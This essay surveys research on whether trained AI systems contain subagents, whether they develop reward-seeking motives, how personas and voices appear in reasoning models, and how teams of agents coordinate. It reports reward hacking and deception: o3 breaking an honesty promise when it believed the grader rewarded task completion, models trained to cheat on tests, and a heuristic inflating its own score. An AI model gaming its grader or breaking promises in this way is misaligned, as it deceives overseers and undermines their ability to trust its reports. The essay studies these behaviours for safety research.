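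A part can influence the signal that selects it without having a goal of its own. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that invented heuristics and rated them partly by the discoveries they contributed to. One heuristic earned almost the highest possible rating by listing itself as a co-discoverer whenever the program found something valuable. This heuristic wasn't a subagent, because it had no other way to raise its rating if Lenat blocked the trick. But a search whose ratings can be inflated this way also rewards any part that can look for new tricks.

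*Tessellating Hills* looked for Wentworth's effect by running gradient descent on a fairly simple mathematical function, and self-reinforcing patterns formed even there. But the function was designed so that moving in certain directions strengthened the patterns that pushed in those directions, so the result shows that the effect is possible, not that it is common in neural networks.

### Subagents created by accident

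Wentworth's argument assumes a search that takes small steps and can get stuck. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe a problem that could arise even in a search without this weakness. They call it subsystem alignment, the problem of building an agent whose parts don't work against one another or the agent as a whole.

One example is an agent that wants to save the world and needs money to do it. If it creates a subagent that only wants to make money, the subagent may propose plans that look profitable but would destroy the world to make even more money. The agent could choose not to create such subagents, but it might still create one by accident. Whenever it searches a set of candidates rich enough to include agents, the best-scoring candidate might be an agent that does well only because a high score serves its own goal.

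The assumption here is that the search can find agents. A list of all short computer programs might contain some, and so might the possible settings of a large neural network, but a list of delivery routes contains none, however thoroughly someone searches it.

A more dramatic argument starts with a mind that has many abilities but little strategy. If one part begins to choose actions for their effect on the distant future, it has a reason to take control of the other abilities, and each one it gains helps it take more. A small strategic part could then spread its control through the mind.

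This argument assumes that any part can use the others' abilities and that nothing already in charge can stop it. In the repair program, a component that can only suggest edits can do little. It could do much more if it could also direct the planner, change file permissions and choose the examples the program learns from next. The argument also does little to explain how a part with its own goal would first arise, since most of a mind's parts may never plan that far ahead.

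### Does strong selection remove these parts?

Cole Wyeth expected further optimisation to turn most subagents into mere components. A part that spends computing power on protecting itself wastes that power, so a version of the system that uses it better should score higher.

In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest possible circuit that performs a task could contain a "daemon", a goal-directed part that performs well only because this serves its own ends. The intuitive argument against this is that a daemon has to work out that doing the task well is in its interests, and a smaller circuit could skip that step and just do the task. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimiser, though they call this speculative.

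The conjecture and Wentworth's argument could both be true, because the conjecture is only about the best circuit, and Wentworth's argument is about what a search finds when it can't reach that circuit. Gradient descent reaches a network through many small changes, so even if a smaller network without the daemon exists, training may have no path to it along which the score keeps improving.

Evolution provides an example of a harmful part that strong selection hasn't removed. In mice, a stretch of DNA called the t-haplotype impairs sperm that don't carry it, so a male with one copy can pass it to more than 90% of his offspring instead of the usual half. Mice with two copies often die before birth or, if male, are sterile, yet the t-haplotype persists in wild populations. This harm is partly why it hasn't spread to all mice. Most genes get no such advantage, and evolution favours other genes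 that suppress this kind of advantage.

Strong selection also removes parts without regard to whether they are honest or share the system's goal. Huang and colleagues studied how models lose their variety of strategies and derived a condition under which training makes a correct solution rarer because it is less general than the alternatives. A narrow but reliable strategy can disappear while a widely useful one with the wrong goal spreads.

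Removing wasteful parts would not fix a model that has the wrong goal as a whole. The goal "go to red things" needs no more machinery than "go to doors", and may need less.

### Why varied training may favour one general motive

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how traits spread during reinforcement learning, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the simplest case, a model shows some trait in a share p of its attempts. Attempts with the trait succeed at a rate of s₁, attempts without it succeed at a rate of s₀, and the average is s. If one round of training reinforces attempts in proportion to their success, the trait's share changes by

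p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₀) ÷ s

Suppose a model mentions the grader, the program that scores its work, in 20% of its attempts. If those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%, the overall success rate is 44%, and the share of attempts that mention the grader rises from 20% to about 27%.

The trait doesn't need to cause the success for training to reinforce it. In one experiment, researchers rewarded only the quality of the action and varied the correlation between quality and an unrewarded trait. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. If p is zero, the formula gives no change, because training can't reinforce something the model never does.

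A trait that helps in many environments has an extra advantage. Suppose a model can solve each type of exercise in two ways. One is a habit that works only on that type, and the model is initially 100 times as likely to use it. The other is to work out what the grader will check, which works on every type. Each update adds 1% to the weight of any approach that works, and the 600 updates are divided equally among the types.

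| Types of exercise | Updates for each habit | Updates for tracking the grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 | The habit is still 100 times as likely |
| 2 | 300 | 600 | Each habit is about 5 times as likely |
| 10 | 60 | 600 | Tracking the grader is about twice as likely as each habit |

*Physics of RL* makes this argument with a more detailed toy model. Reward-seeking that starts out rarer still comes to dominate if training is diverse enough. The boundary where it starts to dominate is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of starting probability against training diversity. Each further tenfold drop in starting probability therefore requires multiplying diversity by about the same factor as the last.

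This works only if what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others, as a commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out. If nothing carried over in the table's example, tracking the grader would get only 60 updates on each of the ten types, and each habit would still be 100 times as likely as tracking the grader.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

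These models suggest that training on many kinds of task could favour a single motive that works across all of them, rather than many small drives like the shards in shard theory. The resulting agent might be more coherent than one with many drives, but have a goal that its developers didn't intend.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model whose goal is to help users and one whose goal is a high score behave the same way as long as the grader rewards helpful work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues distinguished these goals by changing what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

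The researchers trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One set might describe a grader that prefers one way of writing loops and users who prefer another, and the other would swap these preferences. Both copies were given ordinary programming tasks. If each copy writes code in the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader. The documents described only what graders and users preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

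An earlier version of the test failed because it changed only one party's preference. A model that believed the grader liked a certain style often concluded that users liked it too, so the researchers couldn't tell whom it was trying to please. Giving the parties conflicting preferences solved this. On short Python tasks, the new test correctly identified whether each of three specially trained models was trying to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership.

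Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader over users or developers, while their choices between other parties changed comparatively little. In a separate test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

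| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it thought the grader valued honesty, and much less honest when it didn't, so its good behaviour seems to have depended largely on what it believed would earn a reward. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat on tests. That version shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

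These results fit the prediction about general motives, but Højmark and colleagues didn't vary the diversity of the training, so they can't show that diversity was the cause. Their test also measures the behaviour of the whole model, so it can't show whether the model contains an internal search, or whether one part follows the grader while others don't. Finally, a model may seek reward for its own sake or to protect some other goal, and the two would look the same as long as a grader is present.

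vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or o3's training may have had some other feature that matters. At least one trend does extend beyond o3, since OpenAI found that reasoning about the situation itself, rather than the task, increased during this kind of training in o3 and newer models.

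### How general is a general motive?

A motive can cover many tasks without governing everything a model does. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find. It learned to cheat on many kinds of graded task. On tests unrelated to grading or hacking, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that its answer would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

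The motive had spread from some graded tasks to others, but it remained tied to signs of grading. In an earlier experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, a model trained to write insecure code also began to give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. A new motive can evidently spread to the whole model or only to one type of situation, depending on the training. A model with different motives in different situations would be less coherent than one with a single goal, but it wouldn't contain subagents unless those motives competed to control what it did.

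Varied training could also favour motives other than reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a model that wants a high reward for the whole episode from one that wants a high return on each individual action. Training could reinforce either, and the two might behave differently afterwards. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* suggests that the outcome depends partly on the traits a model has before reinforcement learning begins, because traits that are already common tend to grow fastest. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that exploration determines which motives are tested against the reward. A model may therefore influence its own training by how it explores.

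### What keeps a candidate from becoming more

A candidate strategy is safest when it can't plan. A strategy like "undo the latest change" can't develop a goal of its own, no matter how often the repair program tries it. If the candidates are programs or networks that could plan, the designer can limit what they can do during a trial. A candidate that keeps no memory between trials and can't use the system's other abilities has little opportunity to protect itself.

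The system also has to be able to drop a candidate strategy. This is easy if the candidate is a separate item in a store, as in AlphaEvolve, where deleting one program leaves the others unchanged. It is much harder if the candidate is a pattern spread across a network whose other parts have come to depend on it. The designer can reduce this problem by occasionally testing the system without each part, and by letting performance fall for a while to look for a better design.

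Neither precaution helps if the scoring is wrong. The candidate must not be able to alter its own score, as EURISKO's heuristic could, and the tasks must be varied enough that the wrong goal leads to a lower score. Adding a few blue doors would expose an agent that looks for red things. But a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward will score well no matter how many tasks the developers add. They therefore also need evidence that doesn't come from the grader, such as how the model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

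## Do reasoning models contain subagents?

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, or "chain of thought", before they answer. The working often reads like a conversation. The model might propose a method, object that it can't be right, and then try something else. If training can produce parts with their own goals, these exchanges are a natural place to look for them. So far, researchers have good evidence that models write in several voices and can adopt many characters, but no clear evidence that any of these acts as a subagent.

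### Counting the conversation

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave six models 8,262 problems from standard tests of logic, mathematics, science, general knowledge and instruction following. The main comparisons were within two pairs of models. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, but R1 was trained with reinforcement learning to reason and V3 is an ordinary chat model. QwQ-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct form a similar pair. The researchers also told the ordinary models to reason step by step, so that every model produced reasoning to compare.

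Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted instances of four "conversational behaviours" in each chain of thought. The table shows how much more likely each reasoning model was than its counterpart to use a behaviour more than once, controlling for problem and length.

| Behaviour | What the judge counted | DeepSeek-R1 against V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | A question, then its answer | +34.5 points | +45.9 points |
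| Perspective shift | A move to a different idea or approach | +21.3 points | +37.8 points |
| Conflict of perspectives | Disagreement with, or correction of, an earlier idea | +1.2 points (not statistically significant) | +29.3 points |
| Reconciliation | Conflicting ideas combined or resolved | +19.1 points | +34.4 points |

Gemini's counts agreed well with those of a second model and somewhat less well with a human rater's. Agreement with the human rater was 0.63 for question-answering and 0.86 for conflict, where 1 is perfect agreement.

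Conflict matters most for the question of subagents, and the evidence for it in R1 is weak. R1's chains of thought contained an average of 3.2 conflicts, compared with 1.5 in V3's, but R1 also writes much more. When length was controlled for, the two models were about equally likely to show repeated conflict.

The behaviours were more common on harder problems. R1 averaged six conflicts on graduate-level science questions and half a conflict on simple true-or-false logic. These averages don't adjust for length, but they fit the idea that the model's reasoning contains conflicts more often when it is unsure.

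### Can one author write a dialogue?

Kim and colleagues also used Gemini to count the perspectives in each chain of thought and describe the personality and expertise of each. Gemini identified five in R1's answer to a chemistry problem, including a planner, a sceptical checker and a pragmatist who picked an answer under uncertainty. *A Closer Look at the "Societies of Thought" Paper*, a detailed review, estimates from the study's charts that reasoning models averaged 2.9 perspectives and non-reasoning models 1.4.

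Gemini's instructions made such findings likely because they listed words such as "but" and "wait", and any switch from calculating to checking, as possible signs of a new perspective. A student who works out a sum and then writes "but let me check that" could count as two perspectives.

The researchers tested the judge on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true number (0.86), and it matched 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test didn't measure how often the judge would find several speakers in one person's notes. The review adds that the personality scores had no comparable check.

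One of the study's examples shows the difficulty. When V3 rewrote a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire, Gemini found only one perspective in V3's reasoning, but counted two perspective shifts, one conflict and one reconciliation. The study's scoring can therefore count conflict and reconciliation within a single perspective.

### Does the conversation improve the answers?

To test cause and effect, Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small model that learned from R1's outputs. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into thousands of patterns, or features, many of which respond to something recognisable. They chose a feature that responds to expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. At each word, they changed the activity h in one layer to

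h′ = h + s × d

where d is the feature's pattern and s is the strength of the push.

The model then tried 1,024 Countdown puzzles, where the goal is to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. It solved 27.1% without a push and 54.8% with s set to 10, and this push also made all four conversational behaviours more common. Pushing in the opposite direction lowered accuracy only slightly, to 23.8%, perhaps because the model was using little dialogue to begin with.

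In one puzzle, the model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without the push, it soon submitted an equation containing numbers it hadn't been given, but with the push it tried one idea after another until it found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). The push also led the model to check its results about six more times per puzzle, so it may have succeeded by searching longer, whether or not anything inside it resembled a discussion.

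Pushing on randomly chosen conversational features raised accuracy by only 4.2 percentage points more than pushing on random non-conversational ones. This also suggests that most of the 28-point gain came from something specific to the surprise feature, such as a habit of reconsidering.

The push also activated a wider range of features that Kim and colleagues classed as related to personality or expertise. They describe this as broader conflict between features, but they measured how many features were active and how evenly activation was spread among them, not whether the features opposed one another. The labels are also unreliable. One feature is described as responding to social interaction in the personality list and to properties of whole numbers in the expertise list. The second description is more plausible on an arithmetic puzzle.

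The other causal evidence comes from training. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model, on Countdown with a reward that gave 90% of its weight to a correct answer and 10% to the right format. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58% over 250 steps. Question-answering and conflict also became more common, although the reward took no account of them. (A model can consider more approaches within each answer while its answers become more alike from one attempt to the next, so this is compatible with the loss of variety that reinforcement learning often causes.)

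By step 120, the model had begun to write "we", and Gemini found two personas in one of its attempts to make 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44. One tried calculations, and the other commented on how badly they were going but didn't suggest a better approach. After eight combinations that used only addition and subtraction, the model concluded that the puzzle might be impossible, although 44 − 3 × (66 − 56) = 14.

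Finally, the researchers trained some models on worked examples before the reinforcement learning. One group trained on 500 solutions written as dialogues between characters, and another on solutions to the same problems written as monologues. At step 40, Qwen solved 38% of puzzles after the dialogues, 28% after the monologues and about 6% with no examples. The dialogue and monologue groups had nearly the same accuracy by the end. The gap lasted longer with a second small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which by step 150 solved 40% after the dialogues and 18% after the monologues.

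*A Closer Look* considers this the strongest evidence that dialogue itself helps. But the dialogues differed from the monologues in more than format. In one dialogue, a character wrongly rules out a pair of numbers, another objects, and they reach the right answer. The matching monologue contains no mistake. The models may have benefited from seeing errors corrected, which a monologue could also show.

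The researchers also found that training models on Countdown dialogues first helped them learn to spot political misinformation. They compared these models only with ones given no examples beforehand, so the result doesn't show whether the dialogue or the practice in reasoning helped. All of these causal experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whereas R1 has 671 billion.

### Voices, personas and subagents

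*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with the study, describes the findings more boldly, as a "society of thought debating inside every reasoning model". The study leaves open whether its findings reflect a simulated group or a single mind simulating one. *A Closer Look* adds a more modest possibility, that models have simply learned which patterns of speech help them reason.

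To judge the bolder claim, we need to separate three things that a conversation in a chain of thought might reveal.

| | What it is | What would show that it exists | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | A stretch of text that reads like one speaker | Readers can tell where the speaker changes | A few sentences or paragraphs |
| Persona | A character that the model can adopt, with typical traits and opinions | Altering the matching internal activity changes how the model behaves | As long as the context calls for it |
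| Subagent | A part with its own aims | It finds another route when its usual one is blocked | Long enough to affect more than one decision |

A novelist can write a quarrel between two sisters who both want the family house. The novelist may imagine each sister in detail, but neither can stop the novelist from ending the chapter.

The voices in a chain of thought also all come from the same network. In the Countdown training, they shared one reward for the final answer, so no voice got more reward for winning the argument. They resemble the heads in Osband and colleagues' game-playing program in this respect.

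### What lasts beyond one answer?

The evidence for personas is stronger than the evidence for voices, because researchers can find and alter personas inside a model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer questions as 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the average internal activity for each. The characters differed most in how closely they resembled the models' default persona, the helpful Assistant. These personas correspond to measurable activity in a network, unlike those in Lee and colleagues' probability model.

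Pushing a model's activity away from the Assistant persona made it more likely to take on another identity. Qwen 3 32B normally gave its real name and developer when it was told to act as a debugger and asked its name. After the push, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

These personas seem to depend heavily on context. In conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code but drifted away when a user was distressed or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on this scale, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. A persona that worked to stay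 in control should show the opposite pattern, although each message also reflects the conversation before it.

Personas do have preferences. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses work by Gilg and colleagues, who found an internal direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the default Assistant, this direction responds strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing a phishing email. When the model adopts an evil persona, the same direction responds strongly to phishing. The model therefore seems to use one mechanism for the preferences of whichever persona is active. In a coalition of subagents, several sets of preferences would have to influence a decision at the same time.

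It is less clear whether a persona also changes what the model treats as true. *Where is the Mind?* cites a finding by Lampinen and colleagues that a direction separating true claims from false ones depends on the persona. But *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that models could imitate historical figures without much change in how they represented the truth of those figures' beliefs. For example, a model playing a medieval astronomer might still represent the claim that the Sun circles the Earth as false. More intensive character training began to change these representations, most clearly in larger models.

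Models also differ in how they enter a role. *Many Are My Names* (2026) identifies internal features that switch a model between speaking as a detached Assistant and immersing itself in a character. Gemma becomes immersed immediately, while Llama does so gradually over several turns.

*This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes two views that the philosophers Beckmann and Butlin compare. On one view, the candidate for a mind is a stretch of a single conversation during which the model stays in one persona. On the other, it includes every conversation in which the same model occupies that persona. The second kind of persona would last as long as the model, but it couldn't use what it learned in one conversation in another unless something stored that information. Both views require personas to be distinct and stable, and Beckmann and Butlin consider the evidence for this preliminary.

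Most of this research studies the single character a model adopts for a whole reply, rather than several characters arguing within a chain of thought. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) instead tracks how strongly a model's activity matches several persona directions at each step of its reasoning. It then tests whether the matches fit the text, predict correct answers and allow researchers to steer the model. Even a perfect match would identify a persona but not an aim, so researchers still wouldn't know whether the persona was a subagent.

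### How the conversation ends

A chain of thought normally ends in one answer, however many voices it contains. R1's chains of thought contained about two reconciliations each. But the small model that learned Countdown rarely reconciled anything, even as its accuracy rose, and Kim and colleagues infer that its approaches competed instead of combining. Countdown doesn't require compromise, because arithmetic determines whether an equation reaches the target, much as AlphaEvolve's evaluator determines which programs are kept.

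A model often settles on an answer before its written reasoning reaches one. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) estimated which answer a model would give if it stopped after each reasoning step. The estimates typically jumped from short-lived guesses to one confident answer, often in a single step, and the rest of the reasoning didn't change it. Stopping at the jump shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

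Some, but not all, of the later debate is therefore for show. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the final answer from the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1 and another large model. On easy factual questions, the probes could read the answer long before the text revealed it. On difficult science questions, the models seemed to be still working it out. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probes showed a large change of belief, so they usually reflect real uncertainty.

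The inner critic is also less independent than it sounds. *First Try Matters* (2025) studied what eight models wrote after reaching a first candidate answer. Over 90% of their reflections confirmed an existing answer. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) asked models to reflect on failed attempts at an open-ended task. Their results improved, but 85% of the attempts after reflection repeated the original type of failure. A critic with separate knowledge should make different mistakes from the process that wrote the first attempt.

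Decisions about safety follow a similar pattern. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that models gave the same kind of response with or without thinking for 70% to 97% of prompts. When thinking made a difference, it mostly made a model more compliant or more cautious overall, and no model consistently got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The Countdown training also hints at what happens to a voice that is no longer useful. Perspective shifts became more common until about step 160, then declined as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them. A strategy would fade in the same way, but a subagent that aimed to raise objections would have a reason to keep raising them. A direct test would reward a model for answering without checking its work. If the checking stopped, we could predict the change by treating the model as a single agent seeking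 reward, as Jørgensen and colleagues' behavioural test requires. If the checking reappeared in some form that the reward didn't penalise, even on tasks where it lowered the score, the case for a subagent would be stronger.

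## How do teams of AI agents keep to a common purpose?

The voices in a chain of thought share one memory, because each new word can draw on everything the model has already written. Separate agents each have their own context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, and learn about one another's work only through messages and shared files. As a result, a team can easily explore many strategies, but its agents have to work to stay coordinated.

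### From question to answer

Claude's Research feature is a typical team with an orchestrator. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), the orchestrator plans how to answer a user's question and saves the plan outside its context window in case the window fills up. It splits the question into parts and briefs several helpers, usually three to five at once. The helpers search in parallel, each in its own context, and send back what they find. If the orchestrator needs more information, it sends out more helpers. Otherwise it merges the results into a report, and one last agent matches the report's claims to sources.

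Suppose four helpers each read 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and each return a 1,000-token summary. The orchestrator receives 4,000 tokens instead of the full 400,000, which would be twice what its context window could hold. This compression is one of the main benefits of a team, but the agent writing the answer never sees 99% of what the team read.

| Handover | What can get lost | A remedy |
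|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator to helper | The reasons for the task, and what the other helpers are doing | A brief that gives the objective, the output format, the tools and sources to use, and the limits of the task |
| Helper to helper | A discovery that would change another helper's search | A shared database or forum |
| Helper to orchestrator | Doubts, dead ends and details that seemed unimportant | Saving the full result in a file and sending a reference to it |
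| Orchestrator to user | Which evidence supports which claim | An agent that traces claims to sources |

Anthropic learned to write fuller briefs after short ones failed. When the brief was simply to research the semiconductor shortage, one helper studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Sharing a goal wasn't enough to coordinate the helpers, just as two parts of a program with the same utility function can get stuck using the worse of two date formats.

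On an internal Anthropic test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as helpers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. For example, the team found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, whereas the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. But teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. Anthropic thinks teams work mainly because they help put enough tokens into solving the problem.

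### Teams on an equal budget

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave teams and single agents the same total budget, to separate the effect of teamwork from that of a larger budget. They tested nine models on six kinds of task, using four kinds of team. In "independent" teams, the agents worked alone and the system only joined their answers together. The other three kinds had an orchestrator, rounds of debate, or an orchestrator plus some direct communication between helpers.

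| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read a company's filings while another reads news about regulation. Crafting in Minecraft is harder to divide, because the steps have to happen in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to handle the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and used tokens for messages that it could have used for reasoning.

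On web research, the best kind of team improved on a single agent by only 9%. The test and the models differed from Anthropic's, but the contrast suggests that much of Anthropic's 90% gain came from the extra tokens. A team may still be the only practical way to use that many tokens, since a single agent's context window would fill up. Whether a team saves money also depends on the size of the task. claudefa.st, an independent blog, describes web research problems that each require reading about 31 million tokens. On these, a team of cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 helpers under a Claude Fable 5 orchestrator achieved 96% of the score at 46% of the cost. On smaller tasks, splitting the work can cost more than it saves.

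Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, because office tasks are an exception and the statistical evidence for it weakened when the researchers accounted for having only six sets of tasks.

They also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams but only 4.4-fold in teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that errors caused, not the number of wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks on average, compared with 53% for single agents.

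An orchestrator did reduce the rate of one common mistake, overlooking a fact that the system had already established, from 24.1% in independent teams to 8.3%. But letting the helpers also talk directly to one another raised the rate of coordination failures, such as conflicts over who does what, from 1.8% to 12.4%. To classify such failures, Kim, Gu and colleagues drew on *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), in which Cemri and colleagues identified 14 kinds, grouped under poor specification, misalignment between agents and poor verification.

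Larger teams also spend more effort on coordination. Kim, Gu and colleagues' formula predicts that a team of ten would need about 157 turns for a task that takes one agent seven. They conclude that, on a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four each have too little left for reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a somewhat higher limit for building web applications, where each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight.

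### A thousand agents and one proof

Despite both limits, a team of 1,000 agents completed one of the largest proofs a computer has ever checked. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. This took dozens of agents 11 days. Their early attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after a researcher moved them to a platform that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on.

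In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) repeated the work without that platform or a researcher's direction. They gave one lead agent and 999 helpers a list of 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions, 47 results from the first attempt and a shared database. They didn't tell the lead how to organise the team. The team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first attempt and produced a proof one-seventh as long. Each agent needed its own virtual machine because, when agents shared a single machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs exhausted its memory, disk space or processing power.

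The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) describes how the lead divided the work. In the first ten minutes, the lead set up database tables for assigning tasks, sharing plans and recording finished work. It then gave each statement to a group of 16 or 17 agents. After 27 minutes the team had proved three statements, and the helpers judged 47 others too hard for the time available. The lead set those aside and moved almost everyone to the remaining ten, which took about 70 minutes. It later sent about 750 helpers to the hardest part of the proof, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of success. They broke it into 2,418 smaller tasks and finished it.

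Mathematics suits a team this large because the agents can rely on one another's results without discussing how they got them. Once Lean accepts a proof that a function is never zero, any agent can use that fact. The agents also don't have to trust one another, because Lean rejects a faulty proof whoever submits it. AlphaEvolve's evaluator does something similar for whole programs, but Lean can check each small piece separately.

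But a proof checker doesn't stop two agents from proving the same thing, so the team still needed its database. It also can't detect when a statement doesn't mean what its author intended. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website where volunteers' agents attack open problems. Some of their proofs are valid only because someone translated the problem into Lean incorrectly. In the Fermat experiment, Martin and colleagues supplied the statements and definitions, so the team's purpose was fixed before the agents started work.

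Tests can play the same role in programming, although a program can pass every test and still be faulty. Nicholas Carlini (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000, they had produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system. While the tests were separate, each agent could work on a different failure. But building Linux was a single test, so the agents all hit the same fault and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the files, chosen at random, so that different agents met different faults. A checker therefore coordinates a team best when it can test parts of the work separately.

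In another of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 started from a simple prompt and an empty folder and coordinated more than 1,000 agents to build an operating system in eight days. According to takoekino.pro's summary of an Interesting Engineering article, the system started up on an ordinary laptop and had its own kernel (the core of an operating system), file storage, installer and graphical interface. The agents tested components throughout the project, which can show that an installer works but not whether people would find it easy to use.

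### Decisions that nobody mentions

In June 2025, Walden Yan of Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, argued against building teams of agents. Yan reasoned that every action involves unstated decisions, and that agents that can't see one another's work will make conflicting ones. If one agent draws the background of a game and another draws the bird that flies across it, both may follow their instructions and still produce art in different styles. Yan recommended a single agent that remembers everything it has done.

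Anthropic accepted part of this argument when it described its Research feature, warning that teams of agents were a poor fit for tasks with many dependencies, including most programming. The feature avoids much of the problem because its helpers only gather information, and a single agent writes the report.

A year later, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested teams of up to 80 agents on a project with many dependencies. Each team had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, often changed the same files in incompatible ways and then abandoned the changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided these conflicts by hardly sharing any files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Assigning roles or putting one agent in charge made little difference.

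All the games were bad, with confusing controls and a steep learning curve. The newer models had learned to combine their code, but they could do that without any of them deciding what would make the game fun.

Teams did better when the parts of the task were independent. In the same research, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 software projects for security flaws. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent made the final decisions. The team found 266 flaws, while agents working alone in assigned places found 21 using about a quarter as many tokens. In the areas both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. But both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so each explored places the other had missed.

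Pooling information to make one decision was much harder. The researchers gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent had facts of its own that together pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The agents had no conflicting aims, so the groups failed because members didn't share what they alone knew or didn't give it enough weight.

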